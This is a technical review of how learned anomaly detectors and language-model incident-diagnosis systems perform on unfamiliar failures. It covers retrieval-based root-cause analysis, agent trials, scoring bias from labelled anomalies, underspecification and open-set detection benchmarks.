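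Retraining helped the ordinary autoencoder less. Its best F1 rose from 0.614 to 0.886 under gVisor but only from 0.626 to 0.668 under cri-o, and retraining made it worse on both new applications. Yu and colleagues report only F1 for the retrained detectors, so it is unclear whether a detector that raised fewer false alarms also missed more attacks. They warn that a model can forget older behaviour as it learns new behaviour, which matters if both versions of an application remain in service.

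### Fewer false alarms, more missed failures

Operators can also cut false alarms without retraining by raising the alarm threshold. In an invented example, a detector's scores for healthy windows follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0. Recurring failures average 5, and novel ones average 3 because they resemble the known failures less. All three groups have a standard deviation of 1. An update then raises the healthy mean to 1 but leaves the failure scores unchanged.

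| | Healthy windows flagged | Recurring failures caught | Novel failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update, threshold 2.33 | 1.0% | 99.6% | 74.9% |
| After the update, threshold 2.33 | 9.2% | 99.6% | 74.9% |
| After the update, threshold 3.33 | 1.0% | 95.3% | 37.1% |

The update multiplies false alarms by nine but causes no missed failures. Raising the threshold brings false alarms back to 1%, but it halves recall on novel failures, while recall on recurring ones drops by only about 4 points. If one failure in ten is novel, overall recall falls only from 97.1% to 89.4%.

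The effect of raising the threshold depends on how the update changes the scores of failures. If the update raised those scores by 1 as well, the higher threshold would restore the original performance on both groups. The effect also depends on how well the scores still separate healthy behaviour from failures. Under gVisor, the ordinary autoencoder had an F1 of only 0.614 but an AUROC of 0.88, so a better threshold could probably have recovered much of the loss. DeepLog's AUROC was 0.61, so any threshold would have left it with many false alarms, many missed attacks or both.

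Engineers face the same choice when they maintain detection rules by hand. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes an earlier study by Long and Evans of nine years of changes to two public rule collections. They found that for roughly a third of the rules, engineers alternated between widening coverage and suppressing false alarms without settling. When engineers reversed a change, they typically did so within about five days, but that figure excludes every rule that they narrowed and never widened again.

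## How well are incidents with new root causes diagnosed?

Language models seem to diagnose incidents much less accurately when no past incident shares the cause. It is uncertain how much accuracy they lose, because the most detailed studies give a single score for all incidents. In the closest thing to a direct test, GPT-4's explanations overlapped about 40% less with the engineers' wording when researchers gave it random past incidents instead of relevant ones. Agents that gather their own evidence should depend less on past incidents, but in an early trial they failed on incidents whose instructions were spread across several documents.

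### One score for old and new causes

Chen and colleagues compared RCACopilot, their retrieval system from the GPT-4 era, with versions that lacked some of its parts and with other methods.

| Method | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RCACopilot with GPT-4 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| RCACopilot with GPT-3.5 | 0.761 | 0.505 |
| RCACopilot with a different search model | 0.257 | 0.122 |
| GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on past incidents | 0.103 | 0.144 |
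| GPT-4 without past incidents | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| XGBoost | 0.022 | 0.009 |

RCACopilot's performance depended far more on finding the right past incident than on which language model was used to interpret it. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 barely lowered performance. RCACopilot searches its archive with a small text model trained on the service's own incidents, and replacing that model with OpenAI's general-purpose equivalent cut micro-F1 by two-thirds.

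Without access to past incidents, GPT-4 had no way of knowing the team's names for causes, such as "HubPortExhaustion" or "DispatcherTaskCancelled", so even a correct diagnosis would rarely have matched the label. Its score of 0.026 is therefore not a measure of the share of incidents it understood.

Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for incidents whose causes were missing from the archive. If a quarter of the test incidents had new causes, as in the year as a whole, RCACopilot could have correctly diagnosed as few as 6% of them or as many as most of them.

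The paper doesn't explain how it scored invented labels or the answer "Unseen incident". If a quarter of the test incidents were novel and every invented label counted as wrong, the highest possible score would have been about 0.75, slightly below the reported 0.766. Either fewer than a quarter of the test incidents were novel, or some answers to novel incidents counted as correct.

RCACopilot's "I/O Bottleneck" label for a full disk shows how hard such answers are to grade. RCACopilot cited crashes on several machines and errors in functions that read and write data, and concluded that the failing system was struggling with the flow of data. An engineer who took this literally might look for a slow disk or heavy traffic instead of freeing up space. A lenient grader could still give full credit, even though the answer omits that the disk is full. The paper also spells the category both "FullDisk"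 and "DiskFull", which a program comparing exact text would treat as two causes.

### Could the archive contain later incidents?

Chen and colleagues used 75% of the 653 incidents for training and 25% for testing, but do not say whether they split them by date. A random split would leave few novel cases in the test set. If a cause occurred three times in the year, a test incident with that cause would have about a 6% chance of having no match in the training data.

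A random split could also let the system use later incidents to diagnose earlier ones. The similarity formula takes the absolute difference between two dates, so an incident from the following day counts as much as one from the day before. Because most recurrences came within 20 days, the best match could easily be a later incident.

The formula's setting of α = 0.3 suggests that the archive contained incidents close in time to the test cases. If dates are in days and the archive ended when the test period began, an incident from the archive's last day would outweigh an equally similar one from ten days earlier by 20 to 1. The system would keep retrieving much the same few incidents for the next three months or so, making an accuracy of 77% hard to reach. The researchers therefore probably either split the incidents at random or added test incidents to the archive as time passed. Updating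 the archive would be realistic, but a random split would make the result too optimistic.

### GPT-4 with relevant and random examples

In the larger GPT-4 study, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting their incidents by date, putting the first 98,308 in the archive, and testing on 1,000 later ones.

One experiment replaced the 20 most relevant past incidents in GPT-4's prompt with 20 random ones. This is close to a paired test of novelty, because it scores the same incidents with and without useful precedents. One of the measures, ROUGE-L, compares two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 10.3 out of 100 without examples and 19.9 with relevant ones. Its score with random examples was about 12.1, calculated from the reported 65% advantage of relevant over random examples. Relevance therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths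 of the improvement, so little of it comes from learning the format of an answer.

ROUGE-L measures wording, though, and a relevant incident contains the team's vocabulary as well as a possible cause. Relevant examples had an advantage of only about 18% on NUBIA, which is designed to compare meaning, and 1.9% on BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context but varies little between methods. Without relevant examples, diagnostic accuracy could therefore fall less than ROUGE-L does.

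It could also be larger in production, where the search returns the past incidents that look most like the new one rather than random ones. These may have the same symptoms but a different cause, and a plausible but wrong precedent could mislead a model more than 20 irrelevant ones.

Zhang and colleagues' example of a success shows how this might happen. An engineer had reported that work on a network cable was blocked. The archive contained an almost identical report, whose recorded cause was a bug that made data about spare parts and equipment racks inherit incorrectly. GPT-4 repeated that cause nearly word for word, and the diagnosis was correct. If the engineer's report had looked the same but had a new cause, repeating the archived cause would have produced a detailed wrong answer.

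Giving GPT-4 more past incidents as examples did not help. One version scored 19.9 on ROUGE-L with 20 incidents and 17.1 with about 160. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to irrelevant examples.

The engineers responsible for 28 incidents also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. GPT-4's explanations averaged 4.72 for readability but only 2.47 for correctness. A fine-tuned GPT-3 averaged 1.72 for correctness. The readability of GPT-4's explanations could make a wrong diagnosis harder to recognise.

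Many of the lowest scores came from incidents linked to a failure in another service, and excluding these raised GPT-4's average to 2.95. The sample may not have been exactly 28 incidents, because 28 whole-number ratings can't produce the published averages, while 32 can. The percentages reported after the exclusion fit a sample of 24, so the higher average may leave out a quarter of the incidents.

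Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles with completely new incidents. It relies on similar incidents having similar causes, and past records aren't enough to reason about a new cause without current diagnostic data. They did not separately evaluate the method on the 10.7% of incidents without a close match, although their similarity scores would have allowed it.

### Newer models and public incident reports

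Later models have not clearly done better at guessing causes from short descriptions. Tran and colleagues tested eight models on 950 public incident reports, of which 911 state a root cause. The models saw the title and a condensed version of the summary and impact, after two annotators removed sentences that revealed the cause. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for the two OpenAI models and for Qwen3-32B, whose weights are openly available, when the models were given no past examples.

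| Source | Reports | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 120 | 13.9 | 14.9 | 15.0 |
| Google Cloud | 176 | 12.4 | 14.4 | 14.0 |
| Google Workspace | 81 | 15.0 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| GitHub | 144 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| Atlassian | 429 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 12.8 |

GPT-5.2 scored below the older GPT-4.1 on all five collections, and also on BERTScore. This might mean that progress in language models hasn't helped with the task, but the scores are too crude to establish that. On METEOR, another measure of shared words, a small model with 8 billion parameters came first on three of the five collections. Tran and colleagues warn that an answer can closely resemble the reference and still name the wrong cause. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.2.

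A more basic limit is that many of the descriptions contain too little information for a diagnosis. For the Gmail outage of April 2022, the summary states only that email was delayed around the world. A configuration change caused the outage, but a hardware fault or a surge in messages would fit the summary equally well, so no amount of reasoning could identify the cause from it.

Tran and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 the five most similar incidents from the same company. BERTScore improved slightly on all five collections, but results on shared wording were mixed. For GPT-4.1, BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words, fell to zero on Google Cloud and GitHub. The archives held only about 84 incidents for Azure and 300 for Atlassian, compared with the 98,308 that Zhang and colleagues could search. Relevant precedents were therefore probably much rarer, which may be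 why the examples helped less.

Examples improved the models' suggestions for repairs more consistently than their diagnoses, perhaps because an old remedy can work on a new fault.

### Familiar faults in new places

Other systems diagnose faults from telemetry rather than incident reports. In *Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems via Cascaded Conditional Learning with Hypergraphs*, Xie, He and colleagues (2025) tested four of them on applications made up of many small services. The systems had to find the component where the fault began and name the type of fault.

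The researchers used three datasets. One has 1,099 failures from an online system with ten components. The other two have 489 and 700 failures that the researchers deliberately caused in demonstration shopping applications, including overloaded processors, lost network packets and crashed containers. They injected the failures into every component and repeated this five times, so a random split would give a system many near-copies of the test cases to learn from. With 60% of cases used for training, only about 3% of test cases in the shopping applications would have had no counterpart in the training data.

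To make the test harder, Xie and colleagues split the components affected by each failure type, putting 60% in the training data and 40% in the test data. For example, a system might learn to recognise memory exhaustion from failures in the payment and search services, then be tested on it in the recommendation service.

| System | Faulty component ranked first, ordinary split | Result with unseen components |
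|---|---|---|
| CCLH | 88–92% | Fairly stable, but worse at naming the fault type |
| TVDiag | 81–83% | Large decline |
| DiagFusion | 40–53% | Large decline |
| DeepHunt | 31–44% | Fairly stable |

Xie and colleagues present the results of the harder test only in a chart, so exact figures for the declines are not available. CCLH is their own system. Stability alone is not a reason to choose a detector. DeepHunt's results changed little, but it had ranked the right component first in fewer than half of the cases to begin with, and it doesn't name fault types.

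Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to how the systems represent telemetry. DiagFusion and TVDiag first convert telemetry into alerts, then learn a numerical representation of each alert in the training data. A fault in an unfamiliar component can produce alerts that have no learned representation. CCLH and DeepHunt convert the measurements directly into numbers, so they can use similarities that the alerts would hide. This explanation is plausible, but the systems also differ in other ways, and the test did not isolate the effect of representation.

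CCLH's performance dropped more at naming the fault type than at finding the faulty component. The same fault can look very different in two services. An overloaded processor might delay every request in one but only slow background work in another. Finding the component may be easier because the system can compare all the components during the same failure and choose the most suspicious one.

None of these tests included new root causes, because every failure type was in the training data. The test cases were new only in where the failure occurred. Even the locations may have been partly familiar, since the researchers chose the withheld components separately for each failure type. A component withheld for memory exhaustion could appear in training with a network fault.

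To test diagnosis of new causes, evaluators would have to withhold a whole failure type from the training data, such as every case of network delay. CCLH could still identify the right component, but it could not name the failure type, because its classifier chooses only from the types it was trained on. Its overall score would depend heavily on whether the evaluators required both the component and the failure type.

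### Agents that can investigate

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as database queries, and choose its next step based on the results. In principle, it could identify a cause that is not in the archive by finding direct evidence of it.

*Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (Roy, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of GPT-4 with ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. The agent could ask questions about the incident report and search 102,000 past incidents, but it had no access to live systems, which limited what it could investigate. The researchers compared it with two simpler methods that each retrieved ten past incidents. One answered directly, and the other reasoned step by step first. Two researchers judged the answers by hand, and the table covers 97 incidents.

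| Outcome | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38 | 38 | 34 |
| Wrong, with invented facts | 29 | 11 | 4 |
| Declined for lack of evidence | 11 | 19 | 39 |
| Reasoning error | – | 2 | 10 |
| Retrieval error | – | – | 2 |
| Other error | 19 | 27 | 8 |

The agent found slightly fewer causes, but excluding cases where a method declined to answer, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 49% for step-by-step reasoning and 44% for direct answers. In the four cases that only the agent solved, past incidents with similar wording but a different meaning misled the other two methods, while the agent rejected those incidents. This ability would be especially valuable for novel incidents.

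Roy and colleagues call their incidents "out-of-distribution" because the data were confidential and GPT-4 had probably never seen them in training. Many of the incidents may still have had close precedents in the archive, so the study does not show how accurate the agent was on new causes or whether it declined more often on them.

Adding engineers' discussions of past incidents to the archive did not clearly help. The discussions describe how the engineers investigated, but the agent could not repeat their steps because it had no access to the tools they had used.

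In a second trial, an agent did have such access. Roy and colleagues spent four weeks with a Microsoft team that maintains core cloud services, and gave the agent 14 of the team's written guides and a tool for querying databases. In one incident, a setting on a group of machines was reported as no longer matching the central server. If no customers were using the machines, it was a false alarm; otherwise an engineer had to start a repair job. The description in the incident report was empty, so there was no way to tell from the report whether customers were using the machines.

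The agent read the guide, adapted a sample query and consistently recognised the false alarm, often correcting its own mistakes when a query failed. When customers were affected, it had to filter the results further, which it could not do consistently without an engineer's help. On more complex incidents, which required information from several guides, it completed only one or two diagnostic steps before reaching its limit of 20 actions. One guide might contain a sample query and another the database's address, so the agent spent much of its effort assembling a single query.

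### Does fresh evidence make up for a missing precedent?

Evidence about the current incident helps diagnosis. RCACopilot's micro-F1 was 0.379 when it received only the alert and 0.766 when it received a summary of the evidence its handlers had collected. Both versions could draw on past incidents, so the difference came from the information they received about the new one. More data did not always help, since adding the alert to the unsummarised evidence reduced micro-F1 from 0.689 to 0.525.

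But collecting evidence often depends on precedent too. In Chen and colleagues' system, engineers write handlers for types of alert they already know. A handler can still run general checks on an incident with a new cause, such as looking for blocked processes, but the system can't diagnose an incident if no handler exists for its alert. The agent in Roy and colleagues' trial chose its own steps, but it needed written guides to know which database to query, and a new kind of failure may not have a guide.

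The agent may also misinterpret good evidence. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to isolate this problem. Six open-source language models were given a prepared list of alerts from logs, metrics and traces, and a map of the dependencies among the system's services and machines. The models had to name the component where the fault began, the type of fault and the path by which it spread. They did not have to search raw data, write code or find a similar past incident.

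Each model answered in three ways: in one pass, by alternating between reasoning and using tools as in ReAct, and by planning before acting. The tools could only look up alerts and trace connections on the map, which made it easier to attribute a wrong answer to faulty reasoning. In 48,000 runs on two public collections of failures, Riddell and colleagues identified 16 common kinds of reasoning failure. Another language model labelled the reasoning failures, and people checked its judgement. Some of these reasoning failures predicted whether the final diagnosis was correct.

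The experiment is good evidence that missing information isn't the only obstacle, because the models made these errors even when given the evidence. It tested only open-source models, so stronger commercial ones may reason better. It also didn't compare familiar faults with new ones. None of the models received past incidents, but they could have learned about common faults, such as an overloaded processor, in pretraining.

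It is reasonable to expect agents to help diagnose new causes, because they can look for evidence that no archive contains, but this is largely unproven. A longer investigation gives a model more chances to find the cause, but also to make mistakes. In one comparison, GPT-4 was less prone to inventing facts when it worked as an agent, but it made ten reasoning errors, compared with two for the simpler step-by-step method.

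A paired test of an agent with live diagnostic tools would provide more direct evidence. Researchers would have to hide matching guides as well as matching incidents, because a guide written after an earlier failure can reveal its cause as clearly as the incident record does.

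## Why do learned detectors miss unfamiliar failures?

Learned detectors miss unfamiliar failures mainly because their training data only determines how they respond to familiar ones. A classifier can label a new failure as healthy because it looks nothing like the failures in the training data, and a detector trained only on healthy data can rate it as less anomalous than unusual but harmless behavior. Researchers have tested some of these causes by changing the training data and measuring the result. There is much less evidence that irrelevant past incidents lead to wrong diagnoses.

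### The wrong side of the boundary

Suppose a classifier receives a service's memory use and share of failed requests for each five-minute window. In healthy windows, memory use is between 40% and 60%, and fewer than 1% of requests fail. The only labelled failures are memory leaks, with memory use above 85% and at least 20% of requests failing. A threshold of 70% on memory use alone separates the healthy windows from the leaks perfectly.

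Now a faulty program starts to crash and restart every few seconds. Half of its requests fail, but it never runs long enough to use more than 15% of memory. These windows form a third cluster on the left of the chart, on the healthy side of the line. They are further from the line than any healthy window, so a classifier that scores by distance from the line rates the crashing program as healthier than normal.

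A classifier trained on normal data and known anomalies can label a new kind of anomaly normal, a problem that *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls "false negative modeling". Let *h*₁(*x*) be the density of normal data at a point *x*, and *h*₋(*x*) the density of known anomalies. The ideal classifier for separating the two labels *x* normal when *h*₁(*x*)/*h*₋(*x*) is at least some threshold ρ. A new failure may lie where normal data are rare but known anomalies are rarer still. If the densities there are 0.001 and 0.00001, the ratio is 100, and the classifier will probably label the failure normal. In the paper's example, a model trained with high blood pressure as the only sign of illness would class a patient with very low blood pressure as healthy.

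In their experiments on NSL-KDD, an older intrusion-detection dataset, an ordinary neural network did worse than random scoring on two types of unseen attack. Its area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when attacks rank above normal traffic, was 0.345 for denial-of-service attacks and 0.180 for probes. Random scores would have given 0.431 and 0.197. The paper's text and results table differ on which attack type was in the training data, but both list these two as unknown.

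Lau and colleagues then scattered random points across the feature space and labelled them as anomalies, which discouraged the network from treating empty regions as normal. Its scores rose to 0.793 and 0.649. This is fairly direct evidence for the mechanism, because the added points contained no information about either attack.

### Labelled anomalies can distort the score

Labelled anomalies can also make a detector worse at finding other anomalies than if it had learned from normal data alone. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, gave this effect a formal definition. A detector assigns each event a score *s* and raises an alarm above a threshold τ, which it sets for a fixed false-positive rate. Its scoring bias is the shortfall from the best recall that any detector of the same class could reach at that rate:

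bias(*s*, τ) = best possible recall − recall(*s*, τ).

Nobody knows the best possible recall in practice, so the researchers compare two detectors, and the unknown term cancels out. The relative scoring bias is

ξ(*s*, *s*′) = bias(*s*, τ) − bias(*s*′, τ′) = recall(*s*′, τ′) − recall(*s*, τ).

If *s* is learned from normal data alone and *s*′ from both normal data and labelled anomalies, ξ is positive when the labels helped and negative when they did harm.

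Their first formal result expresses ξ in terms of the distributions of scores. Let *F*₀(*t*) be the share of normal events that score at or below *t*, let *F*ₐ(*t*) be the same share for anomalies, and let 1 − *q* be the permitted false-positive rate. Then

ξ(*s*, *s*′) = *F*ₐ(*F*₀⁻¹(*q*)) − *F*′ₐ(*F*′₀⁻¹(*q*)).

The inner term *F*₀⁻¹(*q*) is the threshold, so each half of the formula is a miss rate. Suppose that normal events have an average score of 0 and one type of anomaly has an average score of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.64 and recall is 91%. If labelled anomalies of another type lower this type's average score to 1, recall falls to 26% and ξ is −0.65.

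A second result concerns the number of validation cases needed to estimate ξ with an error of at most ε. If a share α of the cases are anomalies and the score distributions are smooth enough, this number grows in proportion to 1/(α²ε²), so halving either the permitted error or the share of anomalies requires about four times as many cases. The theorem is about measuring the effect and does not prove that labels do harm; the evidence for that comes from experiments.

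Ye and colleagues used three real datasets: 70,000 small pictures of clothing, shoes and bags; 6,435 satellite images of soil and crops; and 100,000 recordings of radio signals in a mobile network, some showing misuse. In each test, they chose one class as normal and one as the labelled anomaly. They then measured recall on every anomalous class at a false-positive rate of 5%. Two of their detectors learned only from normal data, and four also learned from the labelled anomalies.

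The table shows results for clothing, with 6,000 tops as the normal data. Deep SVDD, the detector in the first column, trains a neural network to place normal examples near a central point and scores each item by its distance from that point. The other columns show Deep SAD, which also pushes labelled anomalies away from the centre. Its labelled anomalies were either 600 shirts or 600 sneakers.

| Anomalous class | Tops only | With labelled shirts | With labelled sneakers |
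|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% |

Labelling shirts, which look much like tops, cut recall on boots by 63 percentage points. Labelling sneakers, which look quite different from tops, did almost no harm. The researchers think that separating two similar classes forces a larger change in the scoring, which then affects other anomalies unevenly. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

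Labelling shirts made detection worse for some other classes, but the average doesn't show this. Mean recall over the eight anomalous classes other than shirts was 38% without labels and 40% with labelled shirts, while recall for individual classes changed by as much as 78 points.

The mobile-network data gave a similar result. Labelling one narrowband attack raised recall on both narrowband attacks from almost zero to at least 93%, but lowered recall on the two wideband attacks from 99% to 38% and 50%. The size of the drop depends on the model. When the starting point was an autoencoder, labelling shirts reduced recall on boots only from 98% to 90%. Visual similarity is only a rough guide to how recall will change. Bags and dresses were equally distant from shirts by the study's measure, but recall fell for bags and rose for dresses.

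A later paper, *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024), reports a related bias in ordinary classifiers. Its experiment used coloured handwritten digits and treated all red digits, and the digit one in any colour, as normal. A classifier trained with a broad set of coloured letters as example anomalies had an AUROC of 98 out of 100, while one trained with only blue anomalies had 75. If blue digits made up a sixth of the test anomalies and the second classifier ranked nearly all of them correctly, its AUROC on the other colours was about 70.

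The researchers also trained an image generator to alter each anomaly until the detector accepted it as normal. For a blue zero, the generator produced roughly what a person would expect, such as a red digit or a one. For a cyan five or a yellow eight, it did not produce normal-looking digits, which suggests that the classifier had mostly learned to look for blue. The images are only illustrative, but the drop in AUROC directly tests the effect of narrow labels.

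The closest recent parallel comes from particle physics. Wang (2026), in *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, added eight types of simulated defect to real data from ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. The data was divided into blocks that typically covered one minute. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a classifier caught 43% of defective blocks when it had been trained on all eight types, and 18% when it hadn't been trained on the type of defect present. A scan for unusual patterns, which wasn't trained on defects, caught 25%. For the most severe losses in the muon system, the classifier caught 95% when it had been trained on that defect and none when it hadn't, while the scan caught 25%.

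This supports Ye and colleagues' finding but does not replicate it, because the scan is a different kind of detector, not the same classifier without its labels. Wang suggests that very large deviations occurred in training only as harmless oddities, and that decision trees cannot extrapolate to larger ones. But preventing the score from falling as the measured deviations grew barely changed detection of the most severe unseen hot spots, which are caused by noisy cells (54% before, 53% after). This explanation is therefore at best incomplete.

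### Harmless events that use up the alerts

A detector trained only on normal data avoids these distortions, but it catches a failure only if the failure scores as more anomalous than almost every harmless event. Suppose a service produces 10,000 healthy windows, and its operators accept at most 100 false alarms. Backups and payroll runs account for 150 of those windows, all with scores above 8, so the alarm threshold must also be above 8. A failing disk that scores 6 raises no alarm, even though it outscores 98.5% of healthy windows. Zaro's autoencoder had the same problem with distributed denial-of-service traffic, catching 0.6% of it despite an AUROC of 0.959.

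Harmless variation can make defects much harder to detect. In the ATLAS data, healthy runs of the detector differ by several times more than chance would explain. Wang first compared each block with an average of earlier runs and caught 7% of defective blocks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Comparing each block with the rest of its own run removed most of that variation, and detection rose to 25%. This is close to a direct test of the variation's effect, although the two methods also calculate their scores somewhat differently.

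A single unusual source can also use up most of the false-alarm budget. In one group of 30 test runs, one run that physicists had certified as good produced 79 of the classifier's 105 false alarms. Conditions may have changed during that run, but the public data do not show how.

Detection methods differ in which events they flag as anomalies. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), a paper on finding anomalies in accounting records, cites a benchmark of 30 methods on 57 datasets in which no method that learned without labels was statistically better than the others. Each did best on anomalies that matched its assumptions. For example, a method that compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours was best at finding local anomalies, while one based on distance to the nearest points was best at finding global ones. A detector may therefore leave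 an unexpected kind of failure off its alert list because harmless events better match its assumptions about anomalies.

### Inputs that leave out the new event

Sometimes the information about a new failure never reaches the model. Suppose a log detector counts how often each of 300 known message templates occurs in a session and passes the counts to a classifier. An expired certificate then produces a message that matches none of the templates. If the parser discards that message, the failed session can have the same counts as a healthy one, and the classifier will give both the same score however well it was trained.

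This follows from the design, but it is less clear how many real failures detectors miss this way. DiagFusion and TVDiag may have done so much worse on unseen components because they lacked representations of those components. Engineers could check their own system without training a model by counting the failures whose input is identical to that of a healthy session.

A neural network can also discard useful information during training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that features learned from familiar classes may fail to separate new inputs from familiar ones. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) offers a proof for one case. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help tell one disease from another, so the network drops that information and later cannot tell when an image isn't an X-ray. The proof assumes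 that training keeps only the information needed to predict the labels, and real networks may keep more.

### The nearest precedent

A search for similar incidents returns the closest matches even if none is relevant. Suppose an expired certificate stops a mail server from connecting to other servers, and the archive contains no certificate failures. The closest match might be an incident with the same alert in which the server had run out of ports. A language model diagnosing the failure then receives a detailed account of the wrong cause.

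The claim that such precedents anchor the diagnosis is mostly an inference. The best evidence is four incidents in which similarly worded precedents misled two simpler methods but not the ReAct agent. A direct test would be to diagnose the same new incidents twice, once without precedents and once with the most similar wrong ones.

### Equal on known failures, unequal on new ones

In the memory-leak example, a horizontal line at 10% failed requests separates the training data as well as the vertical line does, and both classifiers are perfect on leaks. The classifier that uses failed requests also catches every window of the crashing program, all of which the memory classifier misses. The training data doesn't favour either classifier, so which one training produces may depend on the type of model or on chance.

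Models that perform equally well on familiar data can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, a problem researchers call underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) analyses it in a simplified model of very wide neural networks. Two networks with different random features have indistinguishable errors on familiar data, but their errors can differ when the inputs shift. The analysis uses a shift chosen based on one particular network, so it doesn't show how often this happens. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) demonstrates the effect more directly by training sets of models that fit the same data but rely on different features and behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

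This helps explain why intrusion detectors that were equally good on known attacks differed so much on unseen families, sometimes even between random seeds. A detector that does better than others on seen anomalies can also do worse on unseen ones. In one test in *IMPACT* (2026), a paper on anomalies in time series, a detector scored 97.1 out of 100 on seen anomalies and 60.7 on unseen ones. Two others scored 53.7 and 51.9 on seen anomalies but 74.5 and 72.2 on unseen ones.

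Differences are not always large. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that accuracy on familiar and shifted data often rose together, with clear exceptions. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of real-world distribution shifts, results varied by an average of 2.6 percentage points on shifted data and 2.0 on familiar data, excluding two naturally more variable datasets. Its models were trained on data from several environments, which may have ruled out some of the worst solutions. Both papers mainly concern familiar tasks under changed conditions, so they are weaker evidence about entirely new types of failure.

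### Would more data on known types help?

Most of these problems would remain even with unlimited examples of known failures. Lau and colleagues' argument applies to whole distributions, not just small samples, so even a classifier with perfect knowledge of normal data and known anomalies could label a new failure as normal. Millions more memory leaks that combine high memory use with many failed requests would not move the vertical line, but a few leaks with moderate memory use might.

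The variety of labelled anomalies also matters more than their number for scoring bias. Ye and colleagues' detector caught 95% of boots when its labelled anomalies were an equal mix of shirts and sneakers, but only 29% when they were all shirts. The mix still left it catching just 5% of trousers, compared with 32% when it had no labels.

More records of healthy behaviour could teach a detector that nightly backups are harmless, but rare harmless events would still compete with failures for alerts. Extra examples cannot restore a log message that the parser discards. A larger archive of known causes might even make retrieval worse for new ones, because it is more likely to contain a convincing but wrong precedent. Some new failures may also produce the same readings as healthy events. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection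 is impossible in general when familiar and new inputs overlap, but argues that real data may often be more favourable than the worst case.

More training data helps with known types of failure. Wang's classifier caught 13% of defective blocks after training on two runs and 43% after training on all the earlier runs of the year, but all of those defects were of types it had already learned.

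## Can training make detectors better at unseen failures?

Training can make detectors better at unseen failures, but the gain on unseen types can be smaller than the gain in the overall score. On four image datasets, a 2026 method raised average AUROC by about 0.12 over a 2022 method when the test mixed known and unseen anomalies, but by 0.07 on unseen types alone. Training on artificial anomalies helps when real failures resemble them. Giving more weight to rare faults, or to the group the detector handles worst, adds no information about failure types missing from the training data.

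### Learning from a few labelled anomalies

Open-set supervised anomaly detection trains on many normal examples and a few labelled anomalies, and aims to catch anomalies of other types as well. Ding, Pang and Shen (2022), in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, introduced a method called DRA for images from factories, hospitals and a Mars rover. A shared neural network turns each image into a grid of features, one set for each small patch. Four smaller networks, called heads, then score the grid:

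1. The seen-anomaly head learns to separate normal images from the labelled anomalies. It averages the scores of the most suspicious 10% of patches, because most defects are small.
2. The pseudo-anomaly head works the same way but learns from invented anomalies. For most datasets, Ding and colleagues cut a random rectangle out of a normal image, changed its colours and pasted it back in a different place, a technique called CutMix. For the medical datasets, they used images from an unrelated glaucoma collection.
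3. The residual head subtracts the features of the image from the average features of five normal images, and learns to recognise labelled and invented anomalies from the difference.
4. The normality head averages all the patches and learns what a normal image looks like as a whole.

Training minimises the sum of the four losses,

*L* = Σᵢ ℓ(*g*ᵢ(*f*(*x*)), *y*ᵢ),

where *f* is the shared network, *g*ᵢ is a head and *y*ᵢ is the label it should learn. In the first three heads, the loss ℓ keeps the scores of normal images near a reference value and pushes those of anomalies well above it. The final score is

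*s*(*x*) = *g*_seen + *g*_pseudo + *g*_residual − *g*_normal.

DRA can catch an unseen anomaly if it looks like an invented one, or if it differs from normal images in a way that the residual head has learned to recognise. It may miss an anomaly that does neither.

### Known and unseen types in nine datasets

Ding and colleagues ran two kinds of test. In the mixed test, the labelled anomalies came from all types in the dataset. In the second test, they came from a single type, which the researchers removed from the test set to leave only unseen types. The table shows AUROC with ten labelled anomalies. DevNet is an older detector that learns from labelled anomalies but has none of DRA's additions, and KDAD learns only from normal images.

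| Dataset | Anomaly types | DRA, mixed | DRA, unseen only | DevNet, unseen only | KDAD, unseen only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD (15 products and materials) | 1–8 each | 0.959 | – | – | – |
| MVTec AD: carpet | 5 | 0.940 | 0.935 | 0.847 | 0.779 |
| MVTec AD: metal nuts | 4 | 0.997 | 0.945 | 0.965 | 0.734 |
| AITEX (fabric) | 12 | 0.893 | 0.733 | 0.683 | 0.580 |
| ELPV (solar cells) | 2 | 0.845 | 0.766 | 0.702 | 0.737 |
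| Mastcam (Mars) | 11 | 0.848 | 0.695 | 0.588 | 0.644 |
| Hyper-Kvasir (digestive tract) | 4 | 0.834 | 0.844 | 0.822 | 0.403 |
| SDD (surface defects) | 1 | 0.991 | – | – | – |
| Optical (industrial surfaces) | 1 | 0.965 | – | – | – |
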